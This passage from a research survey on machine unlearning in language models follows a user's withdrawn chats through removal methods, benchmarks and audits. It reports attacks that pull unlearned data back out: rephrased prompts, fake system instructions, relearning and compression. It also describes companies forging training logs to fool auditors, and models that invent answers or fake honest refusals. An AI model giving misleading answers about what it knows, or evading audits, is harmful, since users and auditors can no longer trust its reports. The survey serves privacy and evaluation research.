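When β = 1, the model starts unchanged, so r = 1 and the weight is 2/2 = 1, which is plain gradient ascent. Once the text has become a hundred times less probable, r = 0.01 and the weight is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02. With a smaller β, the weight falls later. At β = 0.1 and the same r, it is still 0.77. In Zhang and colleagues' simple setting, the model's distance from its starting point grew only logarithmically, so each additional step moved it less.

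The ratio r applies to a whole text, which could be a problem for long ones. The chats in the running example average 1,000 tokens, and at that length r reaches 0.01 when the probability of each token has dropped by less than half a percent. NPO with β = 1 would therefore shrink its updates while every sentence was still almost as likely as before, unless the developer split the chats into short passages.

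*Simplicity Prevails* argues that the comparison with the original model can give a misleading impression of how much the model has forgotten, and that it spreads the unlearning effort unevenly between texts that are easy and hard to forget. The damping also does little early on, when r is still near 1. Lu and colleagues add that NPO still favours improbable text, which includes gibberish.

The forgetting term also acts on words that carry no private information. Most tokens in the message about her sister's illness are ordinary English. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the probability of each token in the answer changes. A large change suggests that the token depends on the fact to be forgotten. They combine this change with a measure of the model's uncertainty to score each token, then apply the forgetting term mainly, or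 only, to the highest-scoring tokens.

### Scrambling what the model computes

As a text passes through a language model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and hands it to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that interferes with these lists, known as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). The developer picks a layer, a random direction u and a size c. With h(x) for the representation of text x and h₀(x) for its representation in a frozen copy of the original model, the two terms are averages of:

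forgetting term: ‖h(x) − c·u‖², for text to forget

retaining term: ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², for other text

The double bars denote distance. Training moves the representations of the unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive noise instead of information.

*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction in which a developer pushes a model's representations matters. A random direction is very unlikely to line up with anything meaningful, because a modern model's representations have so many dimensions, but the developer could also choose a meaningful one. In one experiment, the researchers removed most of a model's hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking by pushing its representations along a direction from negative to positive sentiment. This also reduced the share of negative film reviews that the model recognised as negative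 from 82.5% to 43.9%. Retraining without the hazardous texts would be very unlikely to cause that drop.

Researchers have mostly used RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, and their data shows that this is very different from handling a withdrawal request. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), as in Dang and colleagues' experiments, the forget set is a collection of documents about the unwanted subject, and a set of Wikipedia articles represents everything the model should keep. Neither set has to match the model's training data.

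### Training on replacement answers

A developer can also write new answers to questions about the withdrawn material and train the model on them in the ordinary way. The new answer might be "I don't know", or a plausible invention such as a different name. This avoids the runaway changes of gradient ascent because the model has a definite text to learn.

Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" also said it in reply to common-knowledge questions. Lu and colleagues point out that a model's refusal to discuss certain people can also compromise privacy, because it reveals who asked for removal. For the same reason, CNIL advises against blacklists in output filters.

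Their own method avoids fixed answers by training a classifier to predict which data owner an answer came from, then rewarding the model for answers that the classifier does not trace to the person who left. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the made-up book title scored 0.006 and the gibberish 0.28, so the reward favours the answer that a retrained model would give. But the classifier must be trained on every owner's data, labelled by owner, and a company that has unlinked chats from its users doesn't have those labels.

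### Removal with a proof

For simple models there is a method with a guarantee. Guo and colleagues proved theirs for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With a suitable measure of error, such a model has a single best setting of its weights, where the pulls of all the training records balance. Taking a record away upsets the balance. If Δ is the missing record's pull and H is a table describing how the error curves around the current weights, one calculated jump lands near the new balance point:

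new weights = w + H⁻¹Δ

Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the record's influence function. The jump estimates what the record did to the weights and cancels it.

The updated model usually differs slightly from a retrained one, and the direction of the difference can reveal the removed record. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add random noise to the objective during the original training. The noise can hide only a limited amount of accumulated error, so the developer has to retrain once removals exceed that limit. One of their image classifiers could handle over 10,000 removals, each more than 250 times faster than retraining, while its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Only its last layer needed this treatment, because the rest came from a network trained on public images. Unusual records were the hardest to remove, which is a problem if people are more likely to withdraw them.

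The guarantee doesn't carry over to large networks. Their error has many valleys instead of one, so training without a record might have ended in a different valley, and a jump calculated from the current position can't account for that. The table H also has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would have about 10²¹ entries.

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) approximate the table to make the jump practical for language models. They use the jump to make unwanted outputs less probable while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. They give no guarantee because they don't know how large the approximation error is.

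Koloskova and colleagues found a proof that doesn't depend on the shape of the error. Their procedure first limits the overall size of the weights, then trains on the retain set alone, capping the size of each step and adding random noise to every weight. Each noisy step makes it harder to distinguish a model trained on the withdrawn data from one that wasn't. The proof compares the result with a retrained model put through the same noisy procedure, not with the retrained model itself.

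The noise wipes out most of the model's accuracy, and further training then restores it. One version needed 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on a standard image task, compared with 18 for retraining. The network in that comparison had about 20,000 weights, and the one in its companion comparison had about 4,000. Larger networks have more weights to add noise to, and the total noise grows with the square root of their number. If the limits on size and step length stay the same, going from 20,000 weights to 32 billion makes the total noise about 1,260 times as large.

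*SoK* lists several other attempts to certify removal from deep networks, but still counts the many valleys as a key barrier. The proofs in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) might extend to some models of this kind, but the paper leaves open whether transformers, the networks behind chatbots, meet the conditions.

### Should anyone call this unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model, so they think most of this work is misnamed. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation, and replacement answers as editing or refusal. This seems a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who name the retrained model as their goal and compare their results with one. But making certain answers improbable does not generally produce that model. Many later papers have also dropped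 the comparison and count any failure to give the old answer as success.

The difference matters most when the data taught the model a skill, as in Yoon and colleagues' example of maths solutions used without permission. The example is realistic because several AI companies forbid others to train competing models on their models' answers. If such a company demanded removal, the developer could use NPO to make the model unlikely to produce the original solutions. The model could then pass a removal test made up of the original questions while keeping the skill.

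The retaining term can even preserve the skill the model gained from the unauthorised solutions. If the retain data includes other maths problems, the method penalises any loss of ability on them, even if the model would not have had that ability without the solutions. Under the strict definition, the developer has to accept that loss. A fair test would compare the model's score on new problems with that of a model that never saw the solutions.

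McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover people who revoke access to their data, because the developer must then put removal ahead of the model's performance when the two conflict.

The looser use has a good practical case, much of which Yoon and colleagues set out themselves. For many people the main danger is exposure, and a model that reliably withholds their details solves their problem. Retraining the largest models just for comparison is too expensive. People may not even want the retrained model, since it could invent false details about someone whose real details were not in its training data. For dangerous knowledge, matching a retrained model would be too weak a goal, because a model retrained without one set of virology papers might learn the same thing from others.

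These are good reasons to build such methods, but they don't settle what a company may tell someone who has withdrawn consent. "We have unlearned your chats" sounds like a claim that the chats no longer influence the model, but the company may only have evidence about the model's answers. As a compromise, Yoon and colleagues would accept "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" as separate terms, provided each comes with its own kind of evidence.

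### Unlearning the 200 chats

Suppose the company decides in June to use NPO with a retaining term. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It finds the 200 chats and splits them into short passages.
2. It makes two copies of the May model, freezes one and trains the other.
3. For each passage, it computes the probability under both copies, which gives r and the damping weight, and takes a weighted step to make the passage less probable.
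4. It mixes in other people's chats and general text, and penalises the trained copy wherever its predictions there drift from those of the frozen one.
5. It tests the result and puts the new weights into service.

Zhang and colleagues went through their forget set ten times, which for these chats would mean processing 2 million tokens. With an equal amount of retain text added, a model the size of Olmo 3 32B would need about 42 minutes of chip time, or $1.40 at the price used earlier. That excludes the testing and the trial runs needed to choose β and the λs, which would probably cost far more.

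What the company must still have depends on the method:

| Method | The withdrawn chats | Frozen original model | Retain data | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Sometimes | For the retaining term | – |
| NPO | Yes | Yes | For the retaining term | – |
| RMU | Yes | Yes | Yes, or a stand-in | – |
| Replacement answers | Yes | Sometimes | For the retaining term | New answers |
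| Guo and colleagues' jump | Yes | No | Yes | Noise in the original training |
| Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training | Only to identify what to leave out | No | Yes | – |

Almost every method needs the chats that the user wants deleted. If the company erases them as soon as her message arrives, it can no longer compute r for any of them. If it has cut their link to her account, she may have to send it copies first. It makes sense for the company to unlearn first and then delete both the chats and the frozen May model, which still carries their influence. Under the GDPR, it would normally have a month to do all of this.

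After that it can't repeat the procedure if a later test finds that something survived. McKinney and colleagues suggest a partial workaround for models that go through further training, in which the developer stores the change it made to the weights and reapplies it afterwards. But the company would have calculated that change from her chats, so it would be keeping something derived from them after telling her they were gone.

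## How reliably do unlearning methods remove data?

Unlearning usually stops a language model from answering plain questions about the withdrawn data, but it often fails harder tests. In one experiment with personal details from emails, an unlearned model revealed less than 0.5% of the details when asked directly, but 57% after a short round of further training. Some newer methods do much better on harder tests, but the evidence for them comes from small models, and a good score can overstate how much data was removed.

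### How researchers measure removal

A fair test needs data that the model can only have learned from one place. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors to create such data. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each one, and the researchers trained a model on all 4,000 pairs. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retrained reference model needs only a short training run on the remaining authors.

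The test compares how probable the model finds right and wrong answers:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of the right answer, reworded

The rewording reveals when a model has lost the exact sentence but retained the fact. The ratio is low while the model retains the answer and rises as the model loses it.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retrained reference. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score near 1 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models. But the test can miss large differences when there are few questions to compare. Removing two authors leaves only 40 questions, so even if 50% of one model's ratios and 75% of the other's fell below some value, the difference would not be significant. With 20 authors and 400 questions,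 a gap of about 10 percentage points would be significant.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text from the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. It checks whether a model with 7 billion weights can still continue the withdrawn text word for word or answer questions about it, and whether anyone can detect that the text was in its training data. It also covers what matters to the company, which is whether the model keeps its other abilities and how well the methods handle large removals and repeated requests.

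A model retrained without the removed data still scores above zero on these tests. In the MUSE results reported in *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), the model retrained without the Harry Potter books scored 0.30 out of 1 on questions about them and 0.15 on continuing their text. The scores count overlapping words, and some overlap happens by chance or because the model learned about the books elsewhere. A method that scores far below these figures has gone further than retraining would. Lu and colleagues also found that their retrained model gave some of the removed TOFU answers a much higher probability than others, so no single low number is the right target for all of them.

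Detecting whether a model trained on a text is the job of membership inference. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, and the test uses this to guess which texts those were. Researchers measure its success as the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Pure guessing gives 0.5. MUSE compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

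privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5 and the unlearned model's is 0.7, they differ by 40%. An AUC of 0.3 would reveal just as much, because the removed texts would have become unusually improbable and an attacker could identify them by reversing the test. If the company in the running example lowered the probability of the user's chats too far, it could reveal that she had withdrawn consent. Only one of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tried avoided severe leakage.

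A model can also pass this test without having forgotten anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, trained a model on a collection of emails five times over and then unlearned some of them. The AUC was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 after. Both are worse than guessing, so the test could not detect that the model had trained on the emails, and therefore could not show whether it had forgotten them.

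### Rephrased and indirect questions

TOFU uses direct questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested whether more persistent questioning could draw out information that unlearning was meant to remove. They took a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had learned about all 200 authors and applied four unlearning methods to remove two of them. A second model then wrote questions using eight approaches, including role play, claims of authority, hypothetical framing and half-finished text, and revised the questions that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

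| Model | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that unlearning achieved almost nothing, but they probably overstate the problem. They measure leaks against the model before unlearning, and a fairer comparison would be a model that never trained on the two authors. Such a model might also "leak" quite often by their definition. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests, a smaller model retrained without two authors still scored 0.41 for word overlap with the correct answers, presumably because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question. The judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.92), and the threshold for a leak was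 only 0.2.

The paper's example of a leak has the same weakness. The SimNPO model correctly stated that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is an easy guess from the name. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real leak.

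The differences between kinds of question are more informative, since the same judge scored all of them. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks, in 45% to 70% of replies depending on the method. Claims of authority and fake system instructions produced the most, in 82.5% to 90% of replies. RMU's model leaked in 95% of its replies to half-finished text. A company that tests its model with only one kind of question can easily misjudge how much it leaks.

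Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of cases, but this figure may be too low. The researchers measured leaks by word overlap, which could miss a correct answer in another script if the reference answer was in English. Three of the four languages that don't use the Latin alphabet had no leaks, while German had leaks in 10% of cases.

### Relearning

Clever questions can only show what a model will output in its current state. A relearning test changes the weights slightly to find out what information they still contain. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They split the facts to be removed into two groups, so that knowing one would help as little as possible in guessing the other, and unlearned both. They then trained the model on the first group and asked it about the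 second. Because the extra training contained nothing about the second group, a sharp improvement in the model's answers would mean that the information was still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger were usually able to recover the information that unlearning was meant to remove. Their recovery rates exceeded 88%, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), in which Xiao, Xu and colleagues set out to explain the result and then fix the problem.

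Their explanation concerns the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. For texts on one subject, these lists vary mostly along a few directions that the texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Unlearning mainly changes the few shared directions. Training on any similar text then pushes them back. For a direction in which the texts vary by σ, they estimate the share of the change that T steps of relearning will undo:

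share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here c is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the variation takes 100 times as many steps to restore to the same degree. Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the main directions before calculating the forgetting term, which forces its changes into directions where they are harder to reverse.

They tested it on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using Deeb and Roger's procedure and multiple-choice questions that a guesser would get right about 25% of the time. The table compares RMU with their strongest combination, which adds MCU to two earlier techniques.

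| Knowledge to remove | Before unlearning | RMU, then after relearning | Combination with MCU, then after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Dates of 20th-century events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

After relearning, the RMU models regained between 62% and 90% of what they had lost, and the others between 9% and 18%. The combination also did far less damage to general knowledge. On a test where the original model scored 65.1%, models treated with the combination scored at least 63.8%, while the RMU models scored between 45.5% and 56.8%.

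This is a real improvement, but MCU accounts for only part of it. Adding MCU to RMU alone barely helped on the hacking test, and accuracy still rose to 53.9% after relearning. Most of the gain on that test came from one of the earlier techniques, which filters the training steps in a similar way. The formula implies that a longer attack would recover more, though the researchers argue that the minor directions would remain hard to rebuild. They leave cleverer questions and compressed weights to future work.

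Relearning is also a concern for models whose weights the public can't download. Some companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models, and the companies are likely to keep training the models too. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid some of the unlearning. The company in the running example could remove the user's details in June and unintentionally bring some of them back in a routine update in August.

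### Personal details in emails

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the user's case. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on news articles and the Enron emails, a large collection that a US regulator made public, and compared 19 unlearning methods. They first asked each model for a person's details, such as an email address, then asked again with a few examples in the prompt. Finally, they trained the model briefly on 50 examples and repeated the plain question. As a reference, they also retrained a model on data that excluded the emails.

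| Model | Plain question | With examples | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% |
| Trained to answer "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% |

After further training, the reference model produced 13.1% of the details even though it had never been trained on the emails, probably because work email addresses follow a pattern. The right target in the last column is therefore 13%, and NPO missed it by about 44 percentage points. Training the model to answer "I don't know" was, if anything, worse than doing nothing.

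RMU came close to the target, but it cut the model's score on questions about unrelated news articles from 27.4 to 8.4. Chen and colleagues' own method, which constrains several layers at once, did less damage than RMU, but further training still recovered 30.4% of the details.

Researchers who compared the models layer by layer found that most unlearning methods had changed the final layers, which turn the model's internal calculations into words, but left the middle layers mostly unchanged. The details were still there, and a little training let the models produce them again. The researchers call this general problem shallow forgetting.

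Unlearning also affected records that nobody had asked to remove. The methods in the table were applied to only a fifth of the personal details, yet the rest became harder to extract by nearly the same amount. After unlearning by gradient ascent, further training recovered 54.3% of the targeted details and 54.7% of the others. How similarly two records affected the model's weights predicted how far the forgetting spread, with a correlation of 0.73, but who had emailed whom did not.

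This mostly helps privacy, but the company may be unable to remove one person's data without affecting other people's. If a business has trained a model on its staff directory and one employee withdraws consent, the model may also lose some of her colleagues' details.

### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. This process, called quantisation, can accidentally undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that it could restore knowledge models seemed to have forgotten.

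*QUAIL* (2026) explains why with simple arithmetic. If each weight gets N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is:

gap = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2ᴺ

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the company compresses each one to 4 bits. The gap between neighboring rounded values is 2/16, or 0.125. If unlearning moved a weight by 0.001, the chance that it rounds to a different value is 0.001/0.125, or less than 1%. When most of the weights round to the same values as before, the compressed unlearned model is nearly the same as the compressed original.

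The 2024 paper's remedy is to make larger changes, but only to the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge. At least one recent method works well after compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on MUSE with 4-bit weights. For the news articles, compression raised the score for word-for-word recall from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for answering questions from 19.4 to 28.8. For the Harry Potter books, neither score rose. All of these figures are below the retrained models' scores in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests, so compression did not bring back more than a retrained model would show. Whatever method a company uses, it should test the compressed version that its customers will talk to.

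### Copies and near-copies

A company can remove a piece of data perfectly, yet the model can still retain the information in it if very similar items stay in the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this with small image models in *Forgetting Similar Samples*. They removed one picture, retrained from scratch, and then tried to reconstruct the picture from the new model. The reconstruction still resembled the picture when altered versions of it remained in the training data, but not when the data contained no similar pictures.

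They found much the same when they tested eight unlearning methods on language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. For each question and answer they wanted to remove, they had also trained the model on 50 paraphrases. After they unlearned the original, most models could still answer the paraphrased questions. The paraphrases also made the original harder to remove.

The researchers conclude that even retraining fails to eliminate a record's whole influence, which is the goal of unlearning. That seems too harsh, since what remains in the retrained model comes from other records. If another user wrote something similar and still consents, the company is entitled to keep using it. One of the researchers' remedies for image models is to add the most similar records to the forget set. Applied to people's chats, this could remove the contributions of users who never withdrew consent.

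The company may also miss copies of the user's own words. She might have pasted the same paragraph about her sister's illness into five conversations, or clicked thumbs-down on one of them, in which case the company may have stored a second copy without her ID. If its search finds only the chats still linked to her account, the information will stay in the model because of the other copies, whichever unlearning method the company uses.

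### Invented answers and false refusals

An unlearned model still has to respond when a user asks about the removed material. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) used nine methods to remove hazardous biology from models with 7 and 8 billion weights, then examined the models' answers. They wanted a model that admits it doesn't know and keeps to that answer, but none of the existing methods produced one.

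The model trained with RMU expressed uncertainty or refused on only 1.4% of the questions. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its heart risks, it made up a description, while the model trained with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. A model trained to refuse questions often refused them, but it still had the knowledge, since it picked many of the right answers when the same questions were multiple choice.

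NPO's model often answered multiple-choice questions with "I don't know", apparently because that option had been added at the end of the list. This made the model look more honest, but it picked the last option about as often when Gu and colleagues replaced the words with an irrelevant remark about the weather in California. When they shuffled the options, it chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, about what random choice among five options would give.

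Models also tended to stop refusing after a mild follow-up question. When the researchers trained RMU's model to refuse, it refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both at first and after the follow-up. Their own method, ReVa, steers the model's internal calculations towards the pattern they have when it refuses. This raised the share refused both times to 45%, and to 63% when they started from a different unlearned model.

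A refusal isn't obviously the right answer. Gu and colleagues count a made-up substitute as dishonest. But a retrained model can also make things up, which is why Lu and colleagues treated the invented book title as a success. If the user's sister has epilepsy and the unlearned model tells people she has diabetes, neither sister is likely to be satisfied. But refusing to discuss this one woman's health and no one else's would reveal the request.

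### Side effects and repeated requests

The damage to a model's other abilities can grow with the amount of data removed. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested this on a TOFU model with 1 billion weights. After NPO, the model's score on everything it was supposed to keep was 0.60 with 2 authors removed, 0.45 with 10 and 0.39 with 20. After gradient ascent, the score was zero with 20 authors removed. But in Gupta and colleagues' tests with a larger model, NPO's score stayed close to 0.49 throughout, so the damage depends a good deal on the model and the settings.

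Requests also arrive one after another, and each round of unlearning starts from weights that the last one altered. Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that existing methods could not handle successive requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared their method, BLADE, with a strong competing method, PDU, on the MUSE news articles. PDU's overall score was 0.58 after one request and 0.02 after two, so the model had become useless. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four requests, and also when they quadrupled the size of the forget set.

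BLADE achieves this stability by taking several steps of ordinary training on the retain set before each forgetting step, to repair any damage. It also stops training the model to forget a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, which avoids needless changes to the weights.

Four rounds is still a short test. A company that received ten requests a day and handled them in monthly batches, to meet the GDPR's usual deadline, would need twelve rounds a year, each covering about 300 people's data.

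### How close the best methods come

By TOFU's own measure, the best methods have almost reached the retrained reference. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on a model with 7 billion weights, but for only two authors. Gupta and colleagues' results for 20 authors are stronger evidence because they use 400 questions. In that test, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.984. Its privacy leakage score was −1.06, where zero is ideal, while the other five methods' scores were between 8 and 17 away from zero. Gupta and colleagues ran their indirect questions only on models that had unlearned two authors, so it is unclear how the SimNPO model that unlearned 20 would have done on them.

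The same method did very badly in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests. After SimNPO had supposedly removed 20 authors from their smaller model, the model still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.12 for the retrained reference model. A company can't rely on a method's published score, because it may get a very different result with its own model and settings.

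BLADE has the opposite fault, and often removes too much.

| Test | Measure | Retrained reference | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors | Probability of the removed answers | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| TOFU, 2 authors | Word overlap with the removed answers | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | Questions about the removed text | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| MUSE, Harry Potter | Word-for-word recall | 0.15 | 0.00 |
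| MUSE, news | Questions about the removed text | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| MUSE, news | Word-for-word recall | 0.20 | 0.21 |

BLADE scored 0.81 overall on the first of these tests, while the retrained reference, which is correct by definition, scored 0.66. A method can therefore score higher by forgetting more than it should. Forgetting too much is fine for someone who only wants her details kept private, as long as the gap doesn't reveal that she asked for their removal. On the news articles, BLADE matched the reference's word-for-word recall but could still answer too many questions. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also report that BLADE performs worse when an attacker trains the model on the removed data again.

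BLADE makes all its changes in an adapter and leaves the original weights as they were. This is a drawback when a user withdraws consent, because the company still has a complete copy of the model trained on the user's chats until it merges the adapter into the weights and deletes the originals. The BLADE paper presents the separate adapter as an advantage, because a developer can switch it off if something goes wrong.

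None of these experiments shows that a company can remove particular pre-training records from a frontier model. Their language models have at most 9 billion weights. TOFU and *PrivUn* added the data in a short extra training run, so retraining a model without it for comparison took little compute. Xiao and colleagues removed knowledge that their model had acquired in pre-training, but they measured only the model's accuracy before and after relearning and did not compare it with a retrained model. The user's chats would also leave a weaker trace than the Enron emails, which the model was trained on five times, so there might be less to recover and less for any test to detect. To compare a model like Grok 4 with a retrained version, a company would have to pay for the half-billion-dollar retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

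## How can anyone check that the data is gone?

A user can't confirm that a company has removed her data, though she can sometimes show that it hasn't. An auditor with the weights and the training logs can catch many false claims of removal. But different data could in principle have produced the same weights, so the auditor also has to check how the weights were produced.

### From the chat window

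Suppose the company tells the user in July that it has removed her 200 chats. She can ask the chatbot for her phone number, or paste in half of an old message and see whether the chatbot completes it. If it gives her number, she has good evidence that something survived, although the number might come from the chatbot's memory of past conversations or an old web page.

If the model doesn't produce her messages, she has learned very little, because an output filter would have the same effect. Going by Wei and colleagues' results, the May model probably wouldn't have produced them either. She could make a comparison only if she had tried the same prompts in June and kept the answers, and even then the company may have changed the model for other reasons since.

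### Why the weights can't prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that showing that a model's new weights could have come from training without the chats does not prove that the data is gone. For this check, an auditor might have the weights from before and after the removal, the dataset and a log of the training run.

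Their argument starts from a single training step. The software calculates an adjustment g for each of the b records in a batch and changes the weights by the average:

new weights = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

If another batch without the user's chats has nearly the same average, it produces nearly the same step. The company can therefore replace every batch in its log that contains one of her chats with such a batch, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. The weights don't change, but the log now describes a training run in which her chats never appeared.

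Large batches make forging easier because their averages vary less. If σ measures how much the steps from single records vary, the chance that a batch's step lies at least a distance d from the typical step is at most:

σ² / (b × d²)

If d is a tenth of σ, this chance is at most 10% with 1,000 records per batch, so two random batches both fall within d of the typical step at least 81% of the time. With 100,000 records per batch, the figure is at least 99.8%. Thudi and colleagues also tested forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out a given record and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

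If the argument is right, a company can claim to have unlearned the chats without changing any weights, and nobody could disprove the claim by inspecting the weights or the log. The definition of exact unlearning arguably still holds, because it concerns how likely a procedure is to produce each possible model, and editing a log isn't such a procedure. But nobody can tell from one finished model which procedure the company used.

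Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors must verify the procedure itself. They suggest verifiable computation, which proves that a certain program ran on certain data. This isn't enough alone, because a company could first find a forged batch and then run a verifiable computation on it. Auditors would also need rules about where the batches may come from.

The argument is somewhat reassuring about the user's privacy, because if the company can easily swap her chats for other people's, her chats probably left little in the weights that was particular to her. The company would still be lying if it told her it had retrained the model.

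### How good are the forgeries?

An auditor can test a training log by repeating one of its steps and measuring how far the result differs from the saved weights. Even a genuine log will show some error, because chips add numbers in varying orders and round them slightly differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compares these rounding errors with the errors that forging produces.

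When the forger had to replace a whole batch at standard precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the noise. In bfloat16, a coarser number format, they were about 100 times as large. Replacing one record in a batch of 100 worked better, and in bfloat16 it sometimes left errors no larger than the noise. But the results varied with the record and the stage of training, and a forger has to succeed at every step that used the record.

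An auditor who knows the normal level of noise should therefore catch the existing attacks. Setting the error limit is harder when the auditor's chips differ from the company's. In one example, repeating an honest step on another chip produced an error of 10⁻⁶, so an auditor with a limit of 10⁻⁸ would wrongly reject it. Suliman and colleagues also discuss a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to accept no error, which requires the original hardware, software and random seeds.

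The auditor also has to pick the right steps to repeat. Suppose training took 100,000 steps and the company forged 200 of them, one for each chat. An auditor who repeated 100 random steps would have an 18% chance of including at least one forged step, and repeating 1,000 would raise that to 87%.

The largest model in these tests had fewer than six million weights. Forging may be easier with language models, because companies train them in large batches and at low precision, and a few chats make up only a small part of each batch. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) reviews the replies to Thudi and colleagues and still treats forging as a serious threat. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods as part of a system of zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the data.

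### Auditing the procedure

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests an unlearning procedure by running it many times. In each run, the auditor trains a model on a random half of some candidate records, then unlearns that half. The auditor then guesses from the finished model which records it was trained on. If unlearning works, the guesses should be no better than chance. The more often they are right, the higher the minimum value of ε, which limits how far unlearning may differ from retraining.

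| Method | Minimum ε, small image model | Minimum ε, small text model |
|---|---|---|
| A calculated jump, similar to Guo and colleagues' | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training | About 0 | Not tested |

An ε of 142.5 lets probabilities differ by a factor of about 10⁶², so it is no guarantee. The method with that score has a proof, but only for models simpler than neural networks.

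A low score doesn't confirm a company's claim, although a high score refutes it. Koloskova and colleagues' method scored about zero even when the researchers set its guaranteed ε to 100,000, which guarantees practically nothing. Either the method removes far more than its ε guarantees or the audit misses what is left. The audit is also expensive, since it took 60 runs for each method that lacked a valid proof, and 60 training runs at Olmo 3's price would cost $165 million.

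### Evidence from the company

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a company could produce with its own two models. For each text, it computes:

gap = average over tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

The audit measures how much unlearning lowered the probability of each text. Its score is the chance that a random removed text had a larger drop than a random retained one. On the TOFU benchmark, eight of the eleven unlearning methods passed this audit, but none of them also managed to forget well, keep the model's other abilities and hide the removal from outsiders all at once.

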